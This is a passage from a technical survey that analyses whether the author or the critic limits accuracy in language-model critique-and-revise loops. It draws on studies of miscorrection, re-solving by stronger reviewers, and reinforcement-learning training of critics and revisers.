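Those tests used decisions that Ali had planted. When the models made the original decisions on the policy tasks themselves, few of the decisions were correct, and most met the requirement but weren't the best choice. When Qwen reviewed its own proposals with broad authority, it corrected 2 and spoiled 7. With the gate, it corrected 1 and spoiled none. Mistral corrected 6 and spoiled 4 with broad authority, and the gate blocked all ten changes.

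## Tests that separate the author's share from the critic's

Counts of missed errors, ignored critiques, miscorrections and abandonments show how a loop fails but not which model to replace. To find that out, a developer has to compare loops that differ in only one role.

### The bottleneck as a counterfactual

Take a weak and a strong version of each role. Let a(w, s) be the final accuracy with the weak author and the strong critic, and a(s, w) the accuracy with the strong author and the weak critic. The gains from improving one role are

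$$G_{\text{critic}} = a(w,s) - a(w,w), \qquad G_{\text{author}} = a(s,w) - a(w,w).$$

Each gain is the rise in accuracy when only that role improves, and the bottleneck is the role with the larger gain.

The gains from improving the critic alone and the author alone need not add up to the gain from improving both. Suppose the critic catches half of all errors and the author fixes half of those, so the loop repairs 25%. A critic that caught every error would raise that to 50%, and so would an author that fixed every error the critic caught. Each change alone adds 25 points, but both together add 75, because a repair needs both a caught error and a successful revision. The combined gain can also be smaller than the sum, since an author that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for a better critic to catch.

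*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all four pairings of two models as planner and verifier on tasks that require software tools. The planner writes a plan, the verifier objects to any concrete defect, and the planner revises up to twice. A third model, MiniMax-M2.7, then carries out the plan. The planner is the author here and the verifier is the critic, although they work on a plan rather than a final answer.

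| Author of the plan | No critic | GLM-5.1 as critic | GPT-5.4 as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

When GLM-5.1 is both author and critic, replacing the critic with GPT-5.4 adds 9.3 points and replacing the author adds 0.8, so the critic is the bottleneck. Replacing both adds 5.9 points, which means that once GPT-5.4 is the critic, also using it as the author lowers the score by 3.4 points. With no critic, replacing GLM-5.1 with GPT-5.4 as author adds 10.5 points.

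Jiang, Cheng and colleagues calculate a single figure for each role by averaging its gain over the two orders in which a developer could make the changes. This average, known as the Shapley value, is 7.2 points for the critic and −1.3 for the author in this table, which add up to 5.9. The average still depends on which models are compared. In tests of planners and executors on software repairs, the average gain from replacing Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B was 20.0 points for the planner and −0.5 for the executor. Replacing MiniMax-M2.7 with GLM-5.1 gave average gains of 25.3 points for the planner and 22.6 for the executor.

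Few experiments on critique test all four pairings. Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's feedback with programmers' feedback, and the experiments with near-perfect feedback also improved only the critique. Other researchers have paired trained and untrained versions of the author and critic, as the next section describes.

### One author and three critics

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (September 2026) kept the author model fixed and varied the critic. The author, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Three critics then judged the same solutions: the author model, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20b from a different model family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After a rejection, the author read the critique and revised once. A program, rather than a model, checked the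 numeric answers.

| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected, of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answers kept after rejection | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers kept after rejection | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Abandonments | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

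Self-review caught the most errors but raised accuracy by only 6 points, which is not statistically significant. The critic from another model family caught fewer errors but raised accuracy by 12 points, a statistically significant gain. The 6-point difference between the two final scores is not significant.

In self-review, the critic rejected 18 right answers, but the author kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong ones. Self-review therefore looks safer than it was, because the author's reluctance to change its answers hid most of the critic's mistakes. If the author had given up all 18, accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it scored without any review.

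Tanveer concludes that detection and benefit are "inversely ordered", but this describes only two of the three critics, since Llama-3.1-8B detected the least and also helped the least. The advice to choose a critic by its precision doesn't fit Llama's results either, because both of its rejections were correct and neither improved an answer.

The claim in the paper's title, that the critic's capability does not govern repair, is also uncertain. Tanveer compares miscorrection rates of 39% and 43% and describes them as rates after an attempted change, but they are shares of all rejections. The author model miscorrected 23 of the 32 wrong answers it changed after self-review (72%) and 12 of the 24 it changed after gpt-oss-20b's critiques (50%). The author was the same model both times, so the better critiques may have helped it revise. The errors that only self-review flagged may also have been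 harder to fix.

The study is small and covers only one author, one revision and one difficulty band of one benchmark. The critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, because of a provider's limit on gpt-oss-20b. A critic that can't see the early steps may miss an error in them or object that a sound conclusion lacks support. Even with the shorter input, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances. That can only have lowered its detection rate, but it may also have lowered its count of false rejections.

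The comparison doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from another family or because it was a more capable critic. The same question is unresolved in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which used 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than Claude.

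### Working out the two gains

Tanveer's counts can be used to estimate how much a perfect critic or a perfect author would raise accuracy. As critic, gpt-oss-20b flagged 27 of the 48 wrong answers, and the author repaired 12 of those. A perfect critic would flag all 48 and no right answers. If the author still repaired the same share, it would fix about 21, and accuracy would reach about 73%. If the critic stayed the same and the author repaired every error it flagged, the author would fix 27, and accuracy would reach 79%.

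For self-review, perfect verdicts would help much less, because the author repaired only 9 of 41 flagged errors. At that rate, its final accuracy would be about 62%. If it repaired all 41 but still gave up the same three right answers, its accuracy would be 90%.

On these figures, the author is the bottleneck in both loops. The share of errors that a loop repairs is the critic's detection rate s times the author's repair rate g on flagged errors. A perfect critic would raise this share to g and a perfect author would raise it to s, so the role with the lower rate is the bottleneck, if we ignore right answers that the loop makes wrong. For self-review, s is 85% and g is 22%. For gpt-oss-20b, s is 56% and g is 44%, a gap that three more repairs would have nearly closed.

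This calculation counts every miscorrection as the author's error, although bad critiques may have caused some of them. The estimates would be very different if the critic caused them all. A perfect critic would then turn every miscorrection into a repair, while a perfect author relying on the same critiques could gain only from comments the original author ignored.

| Critic | Who is blamed for miscorrections | Accuracy with a perfect critic | Accuracy with a perfect author |
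|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | author | 73% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20b | critic | 95% | 67% |
| Self-review | author | 62% | 90% |
| Self-review | critic | 89% | 67% |

The truth is probably between these extremes. For the critic to be the bottleneck, bad critiques need to have caused only 3 of the 12 miscorrections with gpt-oss-20b, but 13 of the 23 with self-review.

The counts don't show how many errors bad critiques caused, because Tanveer did not rate the critiques for soundness. Some were certainly bad. On a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, the self-review contained an unjustified general formula that gives 42, when the correct answer is 38. But Tanveer chose the published examples for their clarity, so they are weak evidence of how common such critiques were.

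Both estimates are also optimistic. The errors a critic misses may be harder to fix than the ones it catches, which would reduce the gain from perfect detection. Perfect revision is an even stronger assumption, because an author that could fix every flagged error in its olympiad solutions could probably have solved most of the problems the first time.

### Replacing one role at a time

Two experiments changed the models that filled each role. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) split the author's job between two models, one that wrote the draft and one that revised it. They varied the sizes of the drafter, critic and reviser one at a time, keeping the other two at the largest size. The sizes ran from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters for Qwen3 and from 1 to 27 billion for Gemma 3. The table shows the difference between the best and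 worst scores as the model size in each role changed.

| Task | Qwen3: drafter | Qwen3: critic | Qwen3: reviser | Gemma 3: drafter | Gemma 3: critic | Gemma 3: reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Summarizing news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |

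The critic's size mattered least on all four tasks and on a fifth, story completion. With Qwen3, the reviser's size mattered most on every task, while with Gemma 3, the drafter's size mattered most on three of the first four.

A weak reviser can make a draft worse. With Qwen3, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size scored below the unrevised draft. Yang, Harris and colleagues read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had spoiled a draft and the largest, given the same critique, had not. In 41 cases, the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser had damaged correct parts of the draft while trying to apply it. In the other nine, the small reviser followed misleading advice that the large one ignored.

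These results show that a larger critic adds little, but not that a better critique would add little. On the logic puzzles, human raters judged 64% of the smallest critic's comments and 70% of the largest's to be free of misleading advice. The experiment therefore replaced a mediocre critic with one only slightly better, though the larger one caught more errors. The reviser, by contrast, has to write the whole answer, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters may fail at that however good the critique is.

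In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested whether better critiques helped on writing tasks, using gpt-oss-120b to judge critique quality. Larger critics wrote better critiques of the same drafts, but on average the same author followed them no more closely and its revisions were hardly any better. When authors of different sizes received identical critiques, the larger ones followed them more closely and improved more. This is more direct evidence of the author's share than the comparison by size alone, although writing has no answer key and the critiques a model rates highly may not be the ones an author can best use.

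A critic can still greatly affect a fixed author's results if it has knowledge the author lacks. In *CriticGEC* (2026), Qwen3 corrected grammatical errors in Chinese sentences. Critiques from a model trained for the task raised its F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall but favors precision, from 19.0 to 46.4. Critiques from an untrained Qwen3-8B lowered the score. When the trained critic gave only a verdict, Qwen3 found slightly more errors but made many more wrong edits. Since the verdict came from the same critic, the large gain must have come mostly from the content of the critiques.

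### Revision or re-solving

A strong model that reviews a weak model's answer may improve it only by solving the problem again. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, measured how much of the gain comes from this re-solving. In their setup, the second model reviews the draft and writes the final answer, so it is both critic and reviser.

They compared four conditions:

- The first model answers alone, with accuracy x₁.
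- The second model reviews and improves the first model's draft, with accuracy x₂.
- The second model answers alone and never sees a draft, with accuracy x₃.
- The second model receives the same review prompt as in the second condition, but with a draft that has the usual format and no useful content, with accuracy x₄.

The total gain then splits into three parts:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \underbrace{(x_3 - x_1)}_{\text{re-solving}} + \underbrace{(x_4 - x_3)}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{(x_2 - x_4)}_{\text{content}}.$$

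Re-solving is the gain from having a different model answer the question. The scaffold effect is the further gain from giving that model the review prompt and an empty draft, and the content effect is the further gain from replacing the empty draft with the real one.

The benchmarks were 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, 451 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In one pair of models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the draft and GPT-5-mini reviewed it. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed.

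| Benchmark and reviewer | First model alone | Reviewer with real draft | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini | 12.6% | 20.2% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 39.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 83.9% | 61.1% | 87.0% |
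| LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% |

On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash appeared to improve GPT-4o-mini's answers by 54 points, but it scored 2.5 points higher when it answered the questions without seeing them. On all four multiple-choice comparisons, re-solving the question accounts for most of the gain, and the effect of the draft's content is not significant. A higher score after review by a stronger model is therefore not evidence that the model critiqued the draft. Sending the question straight to the stronger model may work as well and takes one call instead of two.

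A content effect near zero could mean that drafts have no influence, or that they help on some questions and hurt on others. With GPT-5-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, the real draft gave a better result than the empty one on 44 questions and a worse one on 36. But the two conditions without a real draft also gave different results on 60 questions, so random variation between runs may explain many of the differences between the real and empty drafts.

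On programming problems, both reviewers did significantly better with an empty program than with a real but weak draft. GPT-5-mini's loss from using the draft grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. In one case, the reviewer kept a draft's fragile way of reading input and failed, although it could have written a sounder program. Ning and colleagues suggest that a draft's concrete choices lead the reviewer to keep a bad design.

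The scaffold effect on code is harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini solved 61.1% of the problems when asked directly and 87.0% when asked to review a program that did nothing. Keeping the required function name in the empty program made almost no difference. But the review prompt also tells the model to look carefully for errors, so the comparison changes two things at once. GPT-5-mini failed a quarter of the easy problems when asked directly, compared with about a twentieth when it reviewed an empty program. Some of its direct answers may have failed because of how it presented the code. Chen and colleagues tested a similar explanation by extracting a readable answer from reasoning that a model had already written. In the settings where formatting mattered most, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent change in accuracy and the genuine one.

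Ning and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the stronger model wrote the draft and the weaker one reviewed it.

| Benchmark and reviewer | First model alone | Reviewer with real draft | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 77.3% | 72.2% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| GPQA, GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 57.6% | 34.3% | 30.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.0% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
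| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 22.0% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 59.5% | 64.6% | 52.2% | 61.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 51.6% | 28.2% | 26.5% |

Strong drafts helped weak reviewers in every row, and the gain was significant in all but one. But on the multiple-choice questions, the weak reviewers made the drafts worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 27 points higher on GPQA with Gemini's draft than with an empty one, but 32 points lower than the draft itself. The content effect may be slightly overestimated on these questions, because each "empty" draft named an answer option chosen without regard to the question, which could mislead a weak reviewer.

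Tanveer's experiment avoids part of this problem because the original author writes the revision. But a critic that solves the task itself can put its solution in the critique, and the author can then copy it. Tanveer reports no score for gpt-oss-20b working alone, so some of the 12 repairs may be gpt-oss-20b's own solutions, copied by the author.

### Feedback against a fresh start

Re-solving is also an alternative when one model revises its own work. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) had three small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) retry programming tasks on which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each of the 290 task-model pairs received four new attempts in every condition. One condition used a placebo of generic bullet points formatted like the real test feedback.

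| What the model saw besides the task | Pairings solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running the tests | 26 |

Test feedback only made up for the harm done by showing the failed program, since starting afresh worked equally well. Comparing only the second and fourth rows would hide this, because the number of solved tasks more than triples between them. The placebo shows that most of that improvement came from the facts in the feedback and not from the extra text. However, these very small models nearly always fail the tasks, and in a small separate sample the placebo did better than the real feedback. According to *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study by Verma also found that small code models stick too closely to their failed programs and get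 no clear benefit from test feedback over a simple notice of failure.

### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, then reviewed each other's programs and their own. The reviewer could not run the code. It returned either the original program or a corrected one, and the result was graded pass or fail on hidden tests.

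| Draft by | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final programs that passed | Repairs | Abandonments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's and Codex's reviews both significantly improved Codex's programs. Claude's review of its own programs had no net effect, because three repairs were offset by three abandonments, and Codex's review made Claude's programs significantly worse. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review Codex, not the reverse.

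The final scores depend mainly on which model wrote the final program. When Claude wrote it, 89.7% or 91.4% passed, and when Codex did, 82.8% or 84.5% passed. Changing who wrote the draft moved the result by 1.7 percentage points, while changing the reviewer moved it by 5 to 9. This pattern would be expected if the reviewer solved the problem again instead of correcting the draft. Claude working alone did at least as well as any combination with a reviewer.

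Re-solving doesn't explain everything, since Codex passed 71.6% of the problems on its first attempt but more than 80% as a reviewer. It may have benefited from a second look or from the review prompt, as GPT-5-mini did when reviewing an empty program. Some repairs didn't change the algorithm; in one, Claude only removed formatting marks around a working program so that the scoring system could read it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it never had Codex solve each problem a second time without a draft, or review an empty one.

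Codex abandoned 13 drafts, perhaps partly because the instructions required a complete final program and did not ask the reviewer to decide separately whether to intervene. On one problem, Claude had written a working program that kept a list of numbers in order. Codex replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed the tests.

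## What training the author or the critic reveals

Replacing a small model with a large one changes many abilities at once. Training allows a more controlled comparison, because a developer can use the same model as author and critic, then train only one of them. If training one role raises final accuracy more than training the other, this suggests that role was the bottleneck.

That inference depends on four conditions. Both roles must receive the same amount of training data and computation. The role that isn't being trained must stay frozen, so that it can't adapt to its partner. Both loops must use the same test questions and the same rules for when a critique arrives. The training must not simply make the model better at solving the problems.

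The last premise is the hardest to meet. Training might lead the author to account for Maya's pens coming in packs, so that it answers $7 the first time. The loop's accuracy would rise, but the author would be no better at revising. Training might also lead the critic to work out the $7 itself and write it in the critique for the author to copy. In both cases, one of the models has become better at solving the problem, so the loop's score is little evidence of better critique or revision.

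### Rewarding the verdict, then the revision

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that were rewarded. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 or 7 billion parameters served as both author and critic. The researchers first trained the author on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions, then froze it. The critic's training began with 6,000 example critiques.

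The obvious reward for a critic is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Critics trained this way became too cautious. With their feedback, authors abandoned fewer right answers but repaired few additional wrong ones. Xi and colleagues then tried a reward of 1 for a repair and 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. These critics prompted more repairs but did not protect right answers.

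An example shows why the second reward encourages complaints. Suppose that after a rejection the author fixes 30% of wrong answers and abandons 20% of right ones, and leaves accepted answers alone. Under the first reward, the critic gains by rejecting an answer only if it is less than 60% likely to be right. Under the second, the threshold is 88%.

With either reward, the critics got better at judging right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and nothing else. In the second, its reward is

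$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{revision right}] + 0.2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{verdict right}],$$

where each bracketed term counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The critic now earns most for a right revision but still earns something for judging correctly. A further penalty keeps it close to the model that finished the first stage.

| Author and benchmark | Author alone | Critic trained on examples | Critic after both stages |
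|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 36.9% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 66.0% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AQuA | 50.0% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AQuA | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

On MATH, the first stage raised the 3B critic's verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%, but final accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage then raised final accuracy to 48.6%. Training with the second stage alone gave 47.6%. These differences partly reflect the amount of training, since dropping a stage also removes its 500 training steps, and repeating both stages raised final accuracy to 51.0%.

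The author was frozen, as the second premise requires, but it had already learned to revise from critiques, so the same critic might have helped an ordinary Qwen2.5 model less. The author also did not receive equivalent reinforcement learning in the experiment. The results therefore show that a better critic helps, but a better author might help as much or more.

### Better verdicts without better revisions

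*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider gap between judging answers and helping to improve them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques written by a stronger model. Its accuracy at judging answers to the AIME 2025 competition rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the accuracy of the answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%.

Only 14.4% of Qwen's first answers were right, so if the test used an ordinary sample of them, a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 86%, which is higher than the 80.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, provides a better test because about half its first answers were right. Its verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, but its revisions did not improve. Tang and colleagues report that the critics often reached correct verdicts through faulty reasoning and gave vague advice.

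They then trained the critics by reinforcement learning, at first rewarding only correct verdicts. Later they added a second reward equal to the share of the author's new attempts that are right, which the critic receives only when it correctly rejects a wrong answer.

| Model and benchmark | First answers | Untrained critic | Trained on examples | Rewarded for verdicts | Then also for revisions |
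|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4% | 14.5% | 15.0% | 18.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 13.7% | 13.7% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 45.8% | 46.6% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| R1-Distill-14B, AIME 2025 | 49.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-14B, AIME 2024 | 67.6% | 70.5% | 71.4% | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B, OlympiadBench | 77.7% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 80.3% |

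This time, rewarding verdicts alone improved revisions by 1.7 to 4.8 points over training on examples. Adding the revision reward gave Qwen another 2.7 to 4.3 points but made almost no difference to the reasoning model. This may be because a model that reasons at length can find the fix once it knows the answer is wrong, while Qwen needs the critique to explain more. The last column also includes extra training, which may account for some of Qwen's further gain.

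### When the critic becomes the solver

A critic rewarded for correct revisions can earn that reward by solving the problem itself. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics. After a few hundred training steps, it increasingly supplied solutions that the author could follow directly. The reward encourages this because a correct solution that the author always copies earns the maximum, so advice that leaves work for the author can't earn more.

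Critique-RL and RefCritic both train critics on mathematics with rewards of this kind. For RefCritic, Tang and colleagues removed examples that revealed the solution before the first phase of training. Their later reward doesn't penalize critiques that reveal it, so some of the gains may come from copied solutions.

Polezhaev and colleagues mainly trained critics for tasks in which an agent gathers information. In MuSiQue, the agent answers questions that combine two to four facts, searching either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia. The critic, Qwen3-4B, reads the agent's work at a random point and writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. A frozen agent, also Qwen3-4B, continues once from each, and the critic is rewarded if the agent succeeds. In the tests, the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times per question. This setup is similar to a critique-and-revise loop, but the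 agent continues unfinished work instead of rewriting a finished answer.

With the supplied passages, the agent alone succeeded 21.6% of the time. An untrained critic raised that to 23.3%, and the trained critic raised it to 46.9%. The trained critic also helped much larger agents that it had never been paired with. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 38.6% to 51.0% with the trained critic's advice, but fell to 30.2% with advice from an untrained Kimi K3 critic.

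A 4-billion-parameter critic raised Kimi K3's score, perhaps because it had learned when to search again and when to stop. It is unlikely to have helped by knowing more than Kimi K3. On a separate set of web-search questions, Qwen3-4B benefited most from advice to make a specific search, while Qwen3.8-27B benefited most from advice to answer with what it had already found. The critic still sometimes supplied the answer. In one case it named the exact title the agent should return, although the agent had already retrieved that title.

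### Training a model to change the right answers

Researchers have also trained the model that revises. SCoRe, a 2024 method, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own answers. The same model wrote both the first answer and the revision, with no separate critic, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the author's role and how much from the critic's.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B to respond to comments on their answers to multiple-choice science questions. The comments came from fixed templates that opposed the answer, supported it or neutrally asked for a check, and the researchers chose among them at random. The model therefore couldn't learn to switch whenever it met an objection. Its reward depended on how the answer changed:

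| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right (repair) | +1.0 |
| right | right | +0.6 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |
| right | wrong (abandonment) | −1.0 |

A right second answer always earns more than a wrong one, as with an ordinary reward for final accuracy. But the difference is 1.6 when the first answer was right and 1.1 when it was wrong, so abandoning a right answer loses more reward than failing to repair a wrong one. The scheme also creates an odd incentive to start wrong, because repairing a wrong answer earns more than being right twice. Xu and colleagues limit this incentive by putting most of the training weight on the second answer. The average accuracy of the 4B model's first answers fell slightly after training, from 39.2% to 37.9%, but that change is too small to attribute to the reward.

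Xu and colleagues report repairs and abandonments as shares of all questions. Dividing repairs by the share of first answers that were wrong, and abandonments by the share that were right, gives the rates used in the accounting identity. The table shows these rates for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three benchmarks, as the researchers added each component.

| Training | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers abandoned | Break-even accuracy | Final accuracy |
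|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 46% | 45.4% |
| Reward for a right final answer | 44.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 46% | 45.0% |
| Reward by type of change | 45.9% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 66% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted rewards for each type | 46.1% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 74% | 51.2% |
| More weight on the second answer | 46.6% | 15.2% | 3.6% | 81% | 53.0% |
| Separate model chooses the final answer | 46.6% | 25.4% | 9.8% | 72% | 55.6% |

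Rewarding final accuracy made the model change more answers but did not make it better at choosing which ones to change, so the break-even point did not move. The full reward tripled the repair rate and reduced abandonment, avoiding the usual trade-off between holding firm and accepting correction.

The last row shows a different kind of improvement. Xu and colleagues added another model of the same size, which reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. They say it puts the answer into a consistent form, but both repairs and abandonments rose sharply, so the added model seems to have either reconsidered some questions or recovered answers that the scoring program had misread. Accuracy rose here, but if the repair and abandonment rates stayed the same, a model that started at 75% would finish at 74.0% with the extra model and 76.1% without it.

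ReCrit comes closer than most of these studies to meeting the premise about problem-solving, because the 9B model's first answers improved by only 1.3 points. But the comments contained nothing about the science, so the model had to find every repair itself, perhaps by re-solving the question. The experiment shows that training can improve revision, but it does not test whether the author learned to use a sound critique.

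### Training an author to use critiques

In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained both the author and the critic. They concluded that teaching the author to use critiques mattered most, but this seems inconsistent with their own scores.

The author and critic were both Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tasks were online shopping, simulated science experiments and crafting items in a text game. At each step the author proposed five actions, the critic commented on each, and the author chose what to do. GPT-4 wrote the critic's training examples with an expert's completion of the task as input. The author then trained on successful attempts, on pairs of a critique and the action that followed it, and on general conversations.

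The ablation removed one kind of author training at a time from the first round. Without the critique-action pairs, the average score fell from 68.5 to 50.4, the largest drop of the three. But all of these comparisons kept the trained critic, so they rank kinds of author training and can't rank the author against the critic. Results from the same study allow a rough comparison of the roles:

| Author | No critique | Its own critiques | GPT-4o's critiques | Trained critic |
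|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.7 | 10.2 | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Trained on expert solutions | 51.7 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| Also trained on critiques, one round | not given | not given | not given | 68.5 |
| Also trained on critiques, three rounds | not given | not given | not given | 74.2 |

Adding the trained critic to an untrained author raised the score by 48.8 points. With that critic in place, teaching the author to use critiques added 7.1 points in one round and 12.8 in three. On these figures, the critic was the bottleneck at first. The ablated author, trained on solutions alone, scored 50.4, which was below the untrained author with the same critic. Training on solutions alone can apparently make a model worse at using critiques, so part of the benefit of the critique-action pairs seems to come from undoing that harm.

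The comparison still favors the critic, because it was trained on examples based on expert solutions. Its feedback could include what an expert would do next. Training the author directly on expert solutions raised its score by 39.0 points without any critic, and adding the critic then gave only 10.5 more. If one kind of training had taught judgment and the other revision, each should have made the other more useful. The gains overlap instead, as expected if both taught the model how to do the tasks. Some training tasks also came from the science environment's test set, which may have inflated the scores there.

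Some evidence suggests that the author learned to respond to critiques. Over three rounds, the share of its early actions that changed after a critique rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the environment. However, this measure counts any change, including changes the critique didn't call for.

### Training both roles together

If the author and critic both keep changing, an experiment needs a control to show that the critiques still matter. Kim and colleagues included one when they used Qwen3-8B as both author and critic on writing tasks. Their reward comes from a judge, gpt-oss-120b, that reads the draft, critique and revision together. The judge scores whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the author follows it and whether the text improves in that respect, so a critic can't earn a high score just because the author wrote a better second draft.

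Before training the author, Kim and colleagues had it revise the same drafts under different conditions. In one, they shuffled the trained critic's critiques, so each draft received one of the usual style and length that had been written for a different draft.

| What the author received | Change in WritingBench score (draft: 72.33) |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
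| A critique of another draft | +0.55 |
| The untrained gpt-oss-120b's critique | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement with the trained critic would have happened without any critique. The remaining 1.8 points depend on the critique matching the draft, so they can't come from a second attempt alone. This is unusually clear evidence that a critic's comments helped a fixed author. It doesn't show how much the training added, because the comparison doesn't include an untrained Qwen3-8B critic.

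Kim and colleagues then trained the author to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. One long course of critic training followed by one of author training raised the author's WritingBench score to 75.96. Alternating between the two roles for three rounds, with the same total number of training examples, raised it to 76.72. Human raters preferred the alternating version on 36 of 50 prompts and the other on 5. Author training teaches the model to write better first drafts, so these results are weak evidence that it became better at revising.

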